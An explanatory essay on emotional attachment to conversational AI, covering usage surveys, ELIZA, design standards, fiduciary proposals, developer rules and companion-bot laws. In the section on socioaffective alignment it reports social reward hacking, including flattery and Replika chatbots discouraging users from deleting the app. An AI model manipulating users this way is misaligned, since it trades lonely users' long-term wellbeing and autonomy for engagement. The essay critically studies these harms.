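# Design standards for human-like conversational AI and users' consent to emotional attachment

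## Why people grow attached to programs that talk

A conversational agent is a program that people use by talking or writing to it in ordinary language. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are agents sold for friendship, romance or emotional support. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are sold for many tasks, from drafting letters to fixing code, but some people treat them as companions too. The provider is the company that offers an agent and can change or withdraw it.

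Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Attachment is an emotional bond in which the user seeks out the agent and is distressed to lose it. Anthropomorphism is much more common than attachment. For example, people who swear at a printer anthropomorphise it, but few would be distressed to lose it. Attachment is not always harmful. It is worrying when it involves dependence, a continued or growing need for the agent whether or not the user still enjoys or benefits from it.

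### How many people use AI for company

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults before a month-long trial. They found that, over the previous year, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support. Most of this use was occasional, with 8% of the sample doing so weekly and 4% daily. Younger people and heavy users of AI were most likely to have tried it. General assistants were much more common than companion apps, at 68% against 5%, though these percentages presumably cover only the people who had used AI for these purposes.

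In the United States, 27% of adults who use the internet had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which reports an Elon University survey. This is a broad measure, since amusement was one of the seven purposes. The center then questioned a representative sample of 1,000 of these users, of whom 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. In the same sample, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. However, the pollsters recruited people who already used language models "such as ChatGPT", so they may have missed people who use only a companion app. That gap could matter because English-language companion apps have over 16 million daily users and 68 million monthly users worldwide, according to *Me, myself and AI* (2025),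 a report on young people in the UK by the think tank Autonomy.

The broadest evidence on younger people is a 2026 survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, gives the sample as more than 16,000, while Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives it as 15,925. Of the respondents, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, medium ratings of the companionship were more common than high or low ones. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% of the Poles.

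Respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI companionship changes people's social lives, or whether something else explains both. Most companion users in this age group still had at least one strong in-person friendship. About 93% of all respondents had such a friendship, so even if everyone without one was a companion user, nearly four in five companion users would have had one.

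Other surveys give much higher numbers. Autonomy found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 in the UK had interacted with an AI companion. But that figure counts anyone who has tried one even once, and the surveys' questions differ too much for the percentages to be compared.

### ELIZA

People grew attached to programs that talk before language models existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that held typed conversations. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes its simple method. The program scanned the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and reassembled the pieces by a fixed rule. For a sentence beginning "I am", one rule put "How long have you been" in front of whatever came next, so "I am very unhappy these days" became "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The rule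 worked the same way whatever the rest of the sentence meant. If the program found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or, under certain conditions, a reply it had prepared from something the user typed earlier.

Weizenbaum modeled ELIZA on a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's own statements back, because a psychiatrist is one of the few people who can seem to know almost nothing about the world without looking stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker. It maintains the speaker's sense of being heard and understood, which the speaker then defends by crediting the other party, in this case ELIZA, with knowledge and insight.

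*Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, collects Weizenbaum's two accounts of his best-known observation. In 1967 he wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew she was talking to a machine, asked to try it and after a few sentences asked him to leave the room. He retold the story in his 1976 book and concluded that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

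This is thin evidence. It is one anecdote from one witness, the project's researchers have been unable to identify the woman, and their archive work indicates that Weizenbaum tidied up his famous sample conversation before publishing it. "Delusional" is also a strange word for what he described, because a person typing something private may well want her employer out of the room without having any false belief about the typewriter. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam has objected on similar grounds to his view of the secretary as foolish, and sees her as someone who needed a place to put her feelings. But the objection doesn't change the fact that the secretary knew what ELIZA was and confided in it anyway.

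### From seeing a person to feeling a bond

The standard account of when people anthropomorphise is the three-factor theory in *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007). One factor is elicited agent knowledge. People know far more about humans than about any other kind of agent, so they draw on that knowledge when an unfamiliar thing acts, especially if it resembles a person. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an account of Epley's work, explains that even slight resemblances, such as eyes or a voice, can be enough to trigger the idea of a human. A feature with this effect is a human-like cue. Names, claimed feelings and a claimed past are also cues, and fluent conversation is probably stronger than any of them, since until recently only people could hold a conversation.

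Another factor, effectance motivation, is the wish to understand and predict the things around us. Crediting a puzzling object with intentions gives a person some sense of what it will do next. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested this in five studies, reported in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, by varying how unpredictable a nonhuman agent seemed. They found that people who had more need to make sense of the agent anthropomorphised it more. Language models are unpredictable in this way, since the same question can bring different answers on different days. Hardly any user could explain why in terms of the machinery, and it is much easier to say that the program "was trying to cheer me up".

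The last factor is sociality motivation, the desire for contact and affiliation. People who lack company have more reason to see a program as a person. The link between loneliness and AI friendship in the Gallup data fits this explanation, but the same link would appear if AI friendship made people lonelier. Providers control the cues directly and the agent's predictability in part, but they can't control how lonely users are when they start using the program.

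People can grow attached to a program without believing that it is a person. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University ran a series of experiments, published as *Computers are Social Actors*. In one, participants worked with a computer and then rated how well it had done. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more favourably than those who used a different one, much as people soften criticism when they give it face to face. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied that they would be polite to a machine. Nass concluded that a few social cues are enough to make people apply social rules to computers out of habit, and that their beliefs about computers have little effect on this.

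Attachment goes well beyond politeness and takes repeated use. Confiding seems to contribute much to it. Between people, self-disclosure is usually gradual and mutual, because each person risks being gossiped about, judged or burdened with the other's troubles. An agent removes most of those risks, or appears to. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 39% of the American users had told AI things that they would not tell other people, although only 31% had a lot of trust that their conversations were private. One respondent said that, as in a friendship, revealing more about oneself led to deeper conversations. The Express Tribune's *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* describes a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. In it, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot,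 compared with 37% for psychologists and 68% for friends.

Constant availability matters because people soon form a habit of turning to comfort that is always there. A friend may be asleep, busy or tired of the subject. Of the American users, 51% agreed that talking to AI makes them feel better when they are stressed, 38% sometimes chat with it just to feel less alone, and 20% said that it is at times more reliable than friends or family. A person who gets relief from the agent every time, but from friends only some of the time, will probably start going to the agent first.

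Memory is the third reason people usually give. An agent that stores earlier conversations can produce a question about last week's job interview, and users may take this as a sign that somebody knows them. ELIZA's recycled sentences were a crude version of this. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a model's access to earlier chats made no difference to how engaging or likeable participants found it. The month-long trial may have been too short for a shared history to matter much, or designers may overrate memory.

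The American survey's closest measure of how many users are attached enough to be distressed at losing the agent is a question about no longer being able to talk to AI about personal matters. Of these users, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. They make up 27% of American adults online, so roughly one in fifteen of those adults would miss it a lot. The question concerns an imagined loss, and people can misjudge how they would feel. Still, the group who would miss it a lot is smaller than the 31% of users who call their AI a friend, and much smaller than the headline figure.

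These users' beliefs vary a good deal. In the same survey, 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being. One respondent who did not think so wrote that AI "is good at making me feel like it does", and Weizenbaum's secretary seems to have been in a similar position.

### Why language models sound human by default

ELIZA's author wrote the therapist's manner into the program by hand, but a language model acquires a human manner through training. Developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, nearly all of it by people, who write "I", apologise, complain about their jobs and remember their grandmothers. A model that predicts such text well will also produce text like it. This includes emulated empathy, which is output that looks like understanding and sharing a person's feelings, whether or not the model does either.

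In a further stage of training, developers collect people's judgements of the model's answers and adjust the model to make well-liked answers more likely. Kirk and colleagues point out that these judgements typically concern brief, isolated exchanges, while people may use the finished product every day for years. Warmth and flattery do well in brief exchanges, so a model can learn relationship-seeking behaviour without anyone at the company asking for it. Such behaviour invites a personal bond, for example by confiding in users or showing investment in them.

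There is some sign that this is happening across the industry. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, then had another language model, GPT-4.1, use a rubric to score the answers for relationship-seeking behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The exact size of the rise depends on how GPT-4.1 applied the rubric, and the trend alone doesn't show whether the cause was a side effect of training or a deliberate choice by providers who noticed that customers like a friendly product. Customers also add cues themselves. In the American survey, 19% of users had given their AI a name and 16% had customised its personality.

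An agent built on a language model is somewhat human-like by default, and leaving it that way is a design decision. Designers have to decide how human-like it should be. Many adults will say that they know what they are talking to and want the friendly version. The harder question is whether their consent settles anything when the product itself encourages the attachment they are consenting to. Providers also change their models, retire them and go out of business, which raises the question of what they owe people who relied on a bond that the product encouraged and the provider then ended.

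## Applying human-centred design when users may become attached

Designers can use human-centred design to settle questions such as how warm an agent should be. The process is based on studying users, involving them, testing with them and revising. Its main reference is *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), part 210 of the 9241 series from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national bodies that publishes voluntary standards. ISO reviewed the text in 2025 and confirmed that it remains current.

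The principles of human-centred design are older than language models. They work well for products like ticket machines, because using one does not change what people want from it. Talking to an AI companion every day may change what people want from it, and the principles work badly when that happens.

### The design cycle

A team using the standard works through a cycle of four activities. It studies the context of use, which means the users and their goals, tasks, resources and surroundings. From this it writes user requirements. It then produces designs to meet them, often sketches first and then working prototypes, and evaluates the designs against the requirements. Finally, it revises whatever it found to be wrong.

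Human-centred design aims for usability, which ISO defines as how far particular users can achieve particular goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a particular context. All three measures are hard to apply to a companion app. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve their goals, but someone who opens the app at midnight may want both to feel less lonely right away and to have more friends by the summer. Efficiency compares results with the resources spent. Designers normally try to save users' time, but time with the companion is partly what its users come for. A three-hour conversation might be a good evening or a sign of dependence, and designers could not tell which from the usage log.

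Satisfaction is the extent to which a user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet the user's needs and expectations. Most products that meet a user's expectations also meet their needs, but a person may get exactly what they expect from a companion agent every night and still not get what they need.

The standard also states that it doesn't cover health or safety in detail, so a provider can follow it properly and still know little about whether the product is safe for a very lonely person.

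### What the principles mean for a companion

ISO sets out six principles of human-centred design, most of which require more than brief user testing. One is that the design is based on an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments. This includes understanding people the product affects indirectly, which is why ISO prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred". For a companion AI, these people include the user's partner, children and friends.

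The team also can't infer from the product's label what people will use the agent for. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), give the example of a young person who starts confiding in an AI coding tutor. Far more people turn to general assistants for companionship than to companion apps, so a team building a general assistant has to include companionship in the context of use, whether or not the product is advertised for it.

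Users who reflect the range of people the product is for should take part throughout the design process. Volunteers for a study of a companion app will probably be people who like it. Most of those who found it upsetting, or felt it was taking over their free time, have stopped using it, so the team has to seek them out.

Evaluation should drive the design, from early prototypes through to feedback after release. An hour-long laboratory test can show whether people understand a menu, but not whether they will become attached, which takes repeated use. For a companion, the later evidence therefore matters most, but by the time the team collects it, the product is on sale and some customers are already attached. A long pilot with a small group would help, but participants can become attached too, so the team needs a plan for what happens to them when the pilot ends.

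The design process should be iterative because, according to ISO, many needs emerge only during development, as users respond to possible solutions and get better at saying what they want. An unsuccessful revision to an ordinary product annoys users, but testing revisions on live users is harder to justify when the product is someone's companion. After the company Luka withdrew some features of its Replika companions in early 2023, one user compared the result to a partner who had "got a lobotomy".

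The design should also address the whole user experience. ISO includes users' emotions and beliefs before, during and after use, and lists brand image among the causes. So the design covers both an advertisement that promises a friend who never leaves and how a person feels after cancelling. Finally, the team should combine several disciplines. For an AI companion, these would presumably include clinical psychology and some knowledge of grief, which few software teams have. Manzini and colleagues think developers who lack the competence to meet the needs their product addresses should find experts who have it or not build the product.

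### Where the tests mislead

Suppose a user who is thinking about quitting a job tries two versions of an agent. One praises the plan, and the other asks how long the user's savings would last. The user might well prefer the first version that day but the second a year later. A test that records only the first reaction will favour the version that flatters, and the experiments on human-like design give some reason to think that early liking is a poor guide.

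Manzini and colleagues describe this as a gap between revealed preferences, which people show through clicks and ratings, and ideal preferences, which they would have if they were fully informed and had time to think. Developers rely on revealed preferences because they are easier to measure. They also have a commercial reason to satisfy immediate wants, since doing so wins customers.

Longer tests may not reduce this problem, because people's preferences can change, as Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. Work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, has usually assumed that those wants are fixed before people use the system. A relationship with an agent can change both what the user wants and how the user judges whether the agent is providing it. For example, emotional closeness affects people's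 judgement of advice, so an attached user may rate the same answer more favourably than a new user would.

This undermines ISO's reason for iterating. If an AI companion's users ask for more affection in the third round of testing, the team may have discovered an existing need or created a new one, and it can't tell which from a satisfaction survey. With a ticket machine, a new request at that stage probably reflects a need users already had.

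Survey scores rise further when unhappy users leave. If half of 100 users rate an agent 8 out of 10 and the other half rate it 4, the average is 6. If 40 of the unhappy users then leave, the average among those remaining rises to 7.3, even though no one has changed their rating and the agent is no better.

### Judging the relationship by four values

Manzini and colleagues propose that designers ask whether the relationship between user and agent is appropriate, as well as whether the user likes it. Several of them work for Google, which sells its own general assistant. They deliberately set a low standard, under which a relationship is appropriate if it meets certain minimum requirements, and people can otherwise have whatever relationship with AI they like. They derive the requirements from four values they find in good relationships between humans.

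Benefit is the simplest consideration. A relationship needn't always help, but there is a presumption against one whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits. Developers should therefore test for toxic output and bad advice before release and study the effects on users afterwards, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups.

Human flourishing concerns whether the relationship leaves room for a person to grow into who they want to be. The worry is that someone used to a companion who causes no friction may find it harder to put up with people. One Replika user explained the appeal by saying that a robot comes without family, children or friends to deal with: "I'm in control, and I can do what I want." The recommendations are mostly design questions, such as how far to personalise an agent and whether to show adults a notice after very long sessions.

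Autonomy means acting on one's own motives. Attachment threatens it when users find it so hard to part with an agent that their choices are no longer free. A provider could exploit this to obtain private data, for example. Manzini and colleagues recommend against designing agents to create emotional dependence, particularly through content that makes users believe the AI missed them. They also want developers to test for unintended dependence. They suggest a possible model in the professional norms of therapists, who are friendly but take steps to keep an emotional distance.

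Care is a commitment to meeting another's needs. This commitment falls on the provider, because an AI assistant may have no concern for anyone. For example, a visually impaired person might turn down a place on an assistance programme because an AI assistant already helps them get around the city. If the provider then drops that feature, the person has neither the assistant's help nor the place on the programme. A provider that lets people rely on its service should at least reduce the harm when it withdraws it.

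An obvious objection is that people may go to an agent because it is not a human relationship. A person worn out by caring for relatives might want one conversation a day in which nobody else has needs, and it seems officious to mark the agent down for lacking friction. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that their analogy leaves this question open. The objection most weakens the flourishing standard, which rests on a view of what human companionship is good for. It weakens the benefit standard much less, because a harmful product is harmful whatever it resembles, and the care standard hardly at all, because the company providing the agent is made up of people and can keep its commitments.

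The four values are also not ranked. If an agent comforts someone tonight but makes them a little more withdrawn each month, benefit and flourishing conflict, and the designer has to choose between them.

### Designing for preferences that move

Kirk and Gabriel's group propose socioaffective alignment, which means making an AI system serve human goals while taking into account how the system and the user influence each other. It involves three dilemmas within one person's life. The first is whether the system should satisfy the user's present wishes or challenge them for the sake of later ones. The second is that the system can help people decide, but in doing so may shape the preferences they decide with. The third is that it can relieve loneliness while drawing people away from human company.

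In AI safety research, reward hacking means that a system scores well on its measure of success in a way that defeats the measure's purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. Kirk and colleagues worry most about what they call social reward hacking, in which an AI system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions so that it does well on a short-term measure, such as conversation length or ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. Their examples include flattery and Replika chatbots that discouraged users from deleting the app. Their paper opens with a blogger who fell in love with an AI system without wanting or expecting to, and who described feeling "emotionally hijacked".

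The remedies they suggest are deliberate friction, where an agent makes it slightly harder to rely on it for everything, and oversight that detects harmful patterns early and helps users notice dynamics they would reject on reflection. They also want researchers to study real users in natural settings, because much of the existing evidence comes from single sessions.

Kirk and colleagues concede that it is hard in practice to separate legitimate changes in a user's preferences from undue influence. Close relationships change people. Someone who marries a gardener may come to love gardens, and nobody thinks the gardener has done anything wrong. Asking users whether they endorse the change is an unreliable test, because an attached user will judge it by the preferences that the relationship has given them.

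A design team can partly address this problem. It can record what people want from the agent before they first use it and compare that with what they want later. It can also give a feature to a randomly chosen group of users, which shows whether the feature is causing the change. These steps don't show that the change is bad, because people are entitled to drop their old goals, but the team learns more about how its product affects people than it would from a satisfaction score. The provider has to collect information about users' states of mind to do this, and users have to be able to trust the provider with that information.

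### Duties of loyalty

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that conversational agents should meet the same fiduciary standard as lawyers, doctors and investment advisers. A fiduciary has a legal duty to act in the client's interests and not to profit at the client's expense, so a client doesn't have to work out whether their lawyer is secretly helping the other side. The law imposes such duties where one party has knowledge or power that the other can't easily check.

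Erickson bases a company's fiduciary duty on how it designs its agent, whereas earlier proposals for "information fiduciaries" based it on the power companies gain from holding people's data. When a company makes an agent seem attentive, understanding and competent to advise, it takes on the responsibilities of that role. A provider that makes its agent seem more like a trusted friend therefore gives users a stronger claim to be treated as one.

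A fiduciary agent could still aim for engagement, but it would put the user's wellbeing first and change its behaviour when the user was in distress. It would disclose conflicts of interest. For instance, if its platform had taken money from payday lenders, the agent would have to tell a user who asked about small-business loans. It would not share or use private information in ways that harm the user.

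Erickson answers several objections to a duty of loyalty. Erickson argues that the duty can fall on the companies that build and deploy the agent, even if a tool can't owe loyalty itself, and that it is feasible because law firms and medical practices manage it. Another objection is that a loyal agent would undermine users' autonomy by becoming a nag, for example by refusing to recommend a vape because vaping is unhealthy. Erickson would have the agent warn the user and then give the information, as a sensible adviser might, but refuse requests that are illegal or highly unethical.

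One of the two remaining difficulties is divided loyalty. Company officers already owe fiduciary duties to the company, and a companion app that sells subscriptions profits when users can't bring themselves to leave. Private hospitals also have owners, so this conflict doesn't rule out a duty of loyalty, but licensing bodies and courts can punish doctors. No comparable body enforces a duty that a provider announces for itself.

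The other difficulty is that professional loyalty works best when people broadly agree on what a good outcome is. A doctor's patient wants to recover, but it is much less clear what outcome a loyal provider should pursue for a widower who wants to talk to an agent every evening in place of his wife. Erickson is surely right that "best interest" depends partly on culture and context, but the designer still doesn't know what would be best for the widower.

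### IEEE 7014.1

Designers who want more specific guidance can use a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE (2026) covers the ethical use of emulated empathy in general-purpose AI products marketed as companions, personal AI, co-pilots, agents or assistants. It extends IEEE 7014, a broader standard published in June 2024 for any technology that identifies, responds to or simulates emotional states.

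The project officially began in March 2024, and the IEEE's standards board approved the result on 12 February 2026. The published version is dated 12 June 2026, and a reseller lists it at 55 pages. According to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, about 70 people from many countries and disciplines worked on it. Anyone could join the group, which made decisions by consensus. The lab's Andrew McStay chaired it, so the lab knows the work well but also has a stake in it.

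The standard contains 29 recommended practices, covering a product's life from first concept to decommissioning. According to the lab, they address subjects including deception, manipulation, dependence, sexual interaction, flattery, crises, children, and "ghostbots" that imitate the dead. In the lab's summary, providers should be open about the agent being a machine, avoid using tricks to increase engagement, and "design for wellbeing, not time-on-app". The lab also distinguishes performing care from feeling it, and wants designers and regulators to do the same.

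Much of this matches the proposals above, and the subjects covered include fiduciary responsibility. The wellbeing instruction is useful because it rules out the most common measure of success. But it doesn't supply a replacement, so two teams could both follow it sincerely and build very different products.

A convincing performance of care tends to blur the difference between performing it and feeling it, even when the settings page explains that difference. The group evidently found deception a difficult subject. Several of its members wrote the paper *When is Deception OK?* (2024), and IEEE's *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?*, a white paper that draws on the project, reviews a range of positions before reaching its own. Work on the parent standard met similar difficulty. Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* reports that some contributors saw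 ethics as a local or social matter, and that the group never reconciled this with other members' views.

IEEE 7014.1 is a recommended practice, so nobody has to follow it. ISO 9241-210 is also voluntary, but it contains requirements as well as recommendations, and a checklist that a company can use to support a claim of conformance. The Emotional AI Lab expects IEEE 7014.1 to matter because regulators and courts could cite it as evidence of what reasonable design looks like. That is plausible, but it depends on whether they do. McStay (2025) doesn't think a voluntary standard is enough, and argued in *Emulated Empathy* for combining it with regulatory safeguards. Some binding laws on AI companions already exist.

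### Developers' own rules

Companies that train language models also publish rules for them, which can affect a companion more directly than an outside standard does because the company can train the model to follow them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a new version of its rules organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

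OpenAI's new Model Spec deals with the gap between what users want immediately and what they would want on reflection. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI tells its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. This is close to Manzini and colleagues' ideal preferences. The model may help the user reflect, but it may not treat its prediction of what they would conclude "as a decision the user has already made". So an agent could mention to someone that they had planned to see friends tonight, but it shouldn't end the conversation for their own good.

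That is a reasonable answer to the charge of paternalism, but it works less well if the user's reflection comes from the attachment. This problem may get worse because, according to KIberblick's German report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI has removed most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences more closely. If an attached user prefers an ever more affectionate agent, a model that follows style preferences will tend to become one.

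Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude emphasises character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. An outsider can check a rule against a companion's transcripts, for instance by looking for claims that it was lonely. Good character, if training can produce it, should also guide a companion in situations that no rule covers. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, which are common when users become attached.

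Published rules also describe only what a developer intends, and KIberblick notes that OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The rules cover how a model behaves, but much of what encourages attachment is elsewhere in the product, in its notifications, prices and cancellation page.

### Redesigning a check-in message

A hypothetical companion app sends "I missed you today. Where were you?" to anyone who hasn't opened it for a day. Fewer people now respond, so the provider asks a team to improve the message.

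The team first follows the plain method. It interviews 20 regular users, most of whom find evenings the loneliest part of the day, and writes a requirement that the message should feel personal and arrive at about 8 p.m. It drafts three versions. One adds the user's name to the old message, another asks about something the user mentioned last time, and the third only announces that the app is available. A panel of 200 users rates the version with the user's name warmest, and it brings back the most people in a week-long trial. The team adopts it and plans to test a sad face in the next round. The team has completed every step of the design cycle, and it may have produced a message that is more effective at making users feel guilty for going out.

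A defender of ISO could fairly reply that this team skipped long-term monitoring and overlooked everyone except the user. But the ratings were good and gave the team no reason to look further.

With the repairs in place, the team also talks to former users, people who live with current users, and newcomers. It asks the newcomers what they hope the app will do for them over three months. It writes down that the provider makes money when people come back, and because this is a conflict of interest, it stops counting returns as success. It now requires that the message not claim that the app has feelings, that it serve a purpose the user has chosen, and that it be easy to ignore. The resulting draft goes only to people who asked for it: "You wanted a reminder to talk about your interview. Open the chat if you'd still like to."

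The team then assigns users at random to the old message, the new one or none, and follows them for three months. It measures whether they are getting closer to what they said they wanted, how much time they spend with other people, and whether they feel bad about leaving a message unanswered. If those who get no message do just as well, the team drops the message. All this takes far longer than a week, and the provider will probably lose some revenue.

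A team that removes messages saying the app missed the user will also get complaints. Suppose one user writes that she always knew the app didn't miss her, but she liked reading the messages and wants them back. Manzini and colleagues object to content that makes users believe the AI missed them, and she doesn't believe it. A loyal adviser might refuse her if the messages were keeping her at home every night, and might agree if they weren't. She says they weren't, but the team can't easily check, and a year of those messages may be part of why she wants them.

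## Working out which laws cover a product

The same agent can be a regulated companion in one market and an ordinary chatbot in another, because jurisdictions apply different tests. In New York, asking users unprompted emotional questions, such as "I missed you today. Where were you?", is one of the features that legally make an agent an "AI companion".

The team first checks where its users are, because the American and European laws apply to foreign companies that serve people there. China's rules don't mention foreign providers and, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), are unlikely to apply to services run from abroad. The team then compares what the agent does with each law's definition and reads the exclusions, which often determine whether the law applies.

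### What the definitions turn on

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services cover AI services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction, such as care or companionship. Five government agencies issued the measures on 10 April 2026. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), on a Chinese government website, confirms that they took effect on 15 July.

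According to a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), the Measures exclude customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and research only if the service involves no sustained emotional interaction. A provider therefore can't exempt a companion product by calling it a work assistant.

Nobody has yet said how much emotional interaction counts as sustained. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed for the draft rules. A conversation would count as an emotional interaction if it met any two of three criteria: the agent actively recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its answers, and it replies in a structured empathetic style. The test would apply to behaviour, so the same product could move in and out of scope within an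 afternoon. The Chinese scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) think the final definition still needs work and would add a list of examples.

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of the provider's intentions or advertising. The chatbot must give adaptive, human-like responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, video game characters that can only discuss the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers.

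New York defines AI companions by their design. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The word "and" joins the three behaviours, so on a plain reading a system must do all of them to qualify. Marketing matters only in an exclusion for systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

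Twelve American states had passed companion bot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most cover only bots that have human-like features and sustain relationships, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business uses.

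The European Union's AI Act has no category for companions, but Article 50 covers any AI system intended to interact directly with people and requires providers to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list companions alongside customer-support bots. The requirement doesn't apply where it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" and rules it out where the public, including vulnerable people, can use the system.

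Article 5 of the same Act prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits systems that harmfully exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on that list, though a lawyer might argue that it is a social situation. An agent that used a user's affection to talk them into ruinous spending could well breach the article, but one that was merely very agreeable probably wouldn't. The Commission stresses that complying with Article 50 doesn't make a system lawful under Article 5.

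### Three products under three regimes

Suppose a company sells three agents. The first is a romance app whose characters remember users and message them first. The second is a general assistant advertised for office work that also remembers earlier conversations and answers warmly when someone describes a bad day. The third is a shop's service bot called Mia, which handles orders and returns.

| Agent | China's Measures | California's SB 243 | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
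|---|---|---|---|
| Romance app | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General assistant with memory | Only if the emotional interaction is sustained | Probably | Yes |
| Shop's service bot | No, if it sticks to service | No, if customer service is its only use | Yes |

Article 50 clearly applies to the romance app. Its provider might argue that anyone who downloads an AI girlfriend obviously knows it is an AI, but the exception for obvious cases isn't available for an app that is open to the general public.

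California and China treat general assistants differently. California's law may cover them because they can sustain a relationship over many conversations and meet social needs, and it is hard to argue that productivity is their only use when people also use them for company. In China, coverage depends on what happens in the conversations. China's largest providers have so far acted as if their assistants were outside the rules, but that is their own reading and it remains untested. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that Doubao and Qwen, with roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users, shut down their user-built personas around the July deadline and left their general assistants alone.

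New York's law probably wouldn't cover the assistant, because it remembers users and discusses personal matters but doesn't ask unprompted questions about their feelings. If a designer adds a friendly evening check-in, the assistant would have all three features the law requires. The company could still claim the exclusion for efficiency tools, but its case would be weaker.

Mia is exempt in California and China as a customer service bot, but a bot built on a language model may also chat about a customer's divorce. The safest course is to prevent it from doing so. The New York State Senate's bill *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) would exempt a service bot only if it can't respond on other topics. In the EU, Mia needs a disclosure even if it only handles routine service questions, because the Commission expects that people may mistake a helpdesk bot's replies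 for a human's.

### Whether the definitions are too broad

Business lawyers object that definitions like California's cover ordinary assistants. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, points out that SB 243 applies based on a system's capabilities, not its purpose, so many general-purpose language models fall under it. *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives the example of a hotel's AI concierge. The hotel hopes guests will like the concierge enough to keep talking and perhaps book a longer stay. The hotel didn't set out to build a companion, but the bot's charm could bring it under the law. A cautious hotel might make the bot less friendly and remove its memory, which would make it less useful and protect hardly anyone.

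The British survey by Kirk and colleagues found that people use ordinary assistants as companions far more than they use companion apps. A law limited to products sold as companions would therefore miss most use of AI for companionship, and a provider could avoid the law by changing its advertising. According to Just Security, China's rules don't yet provide a clear way to classify a tool that becomes a companion.

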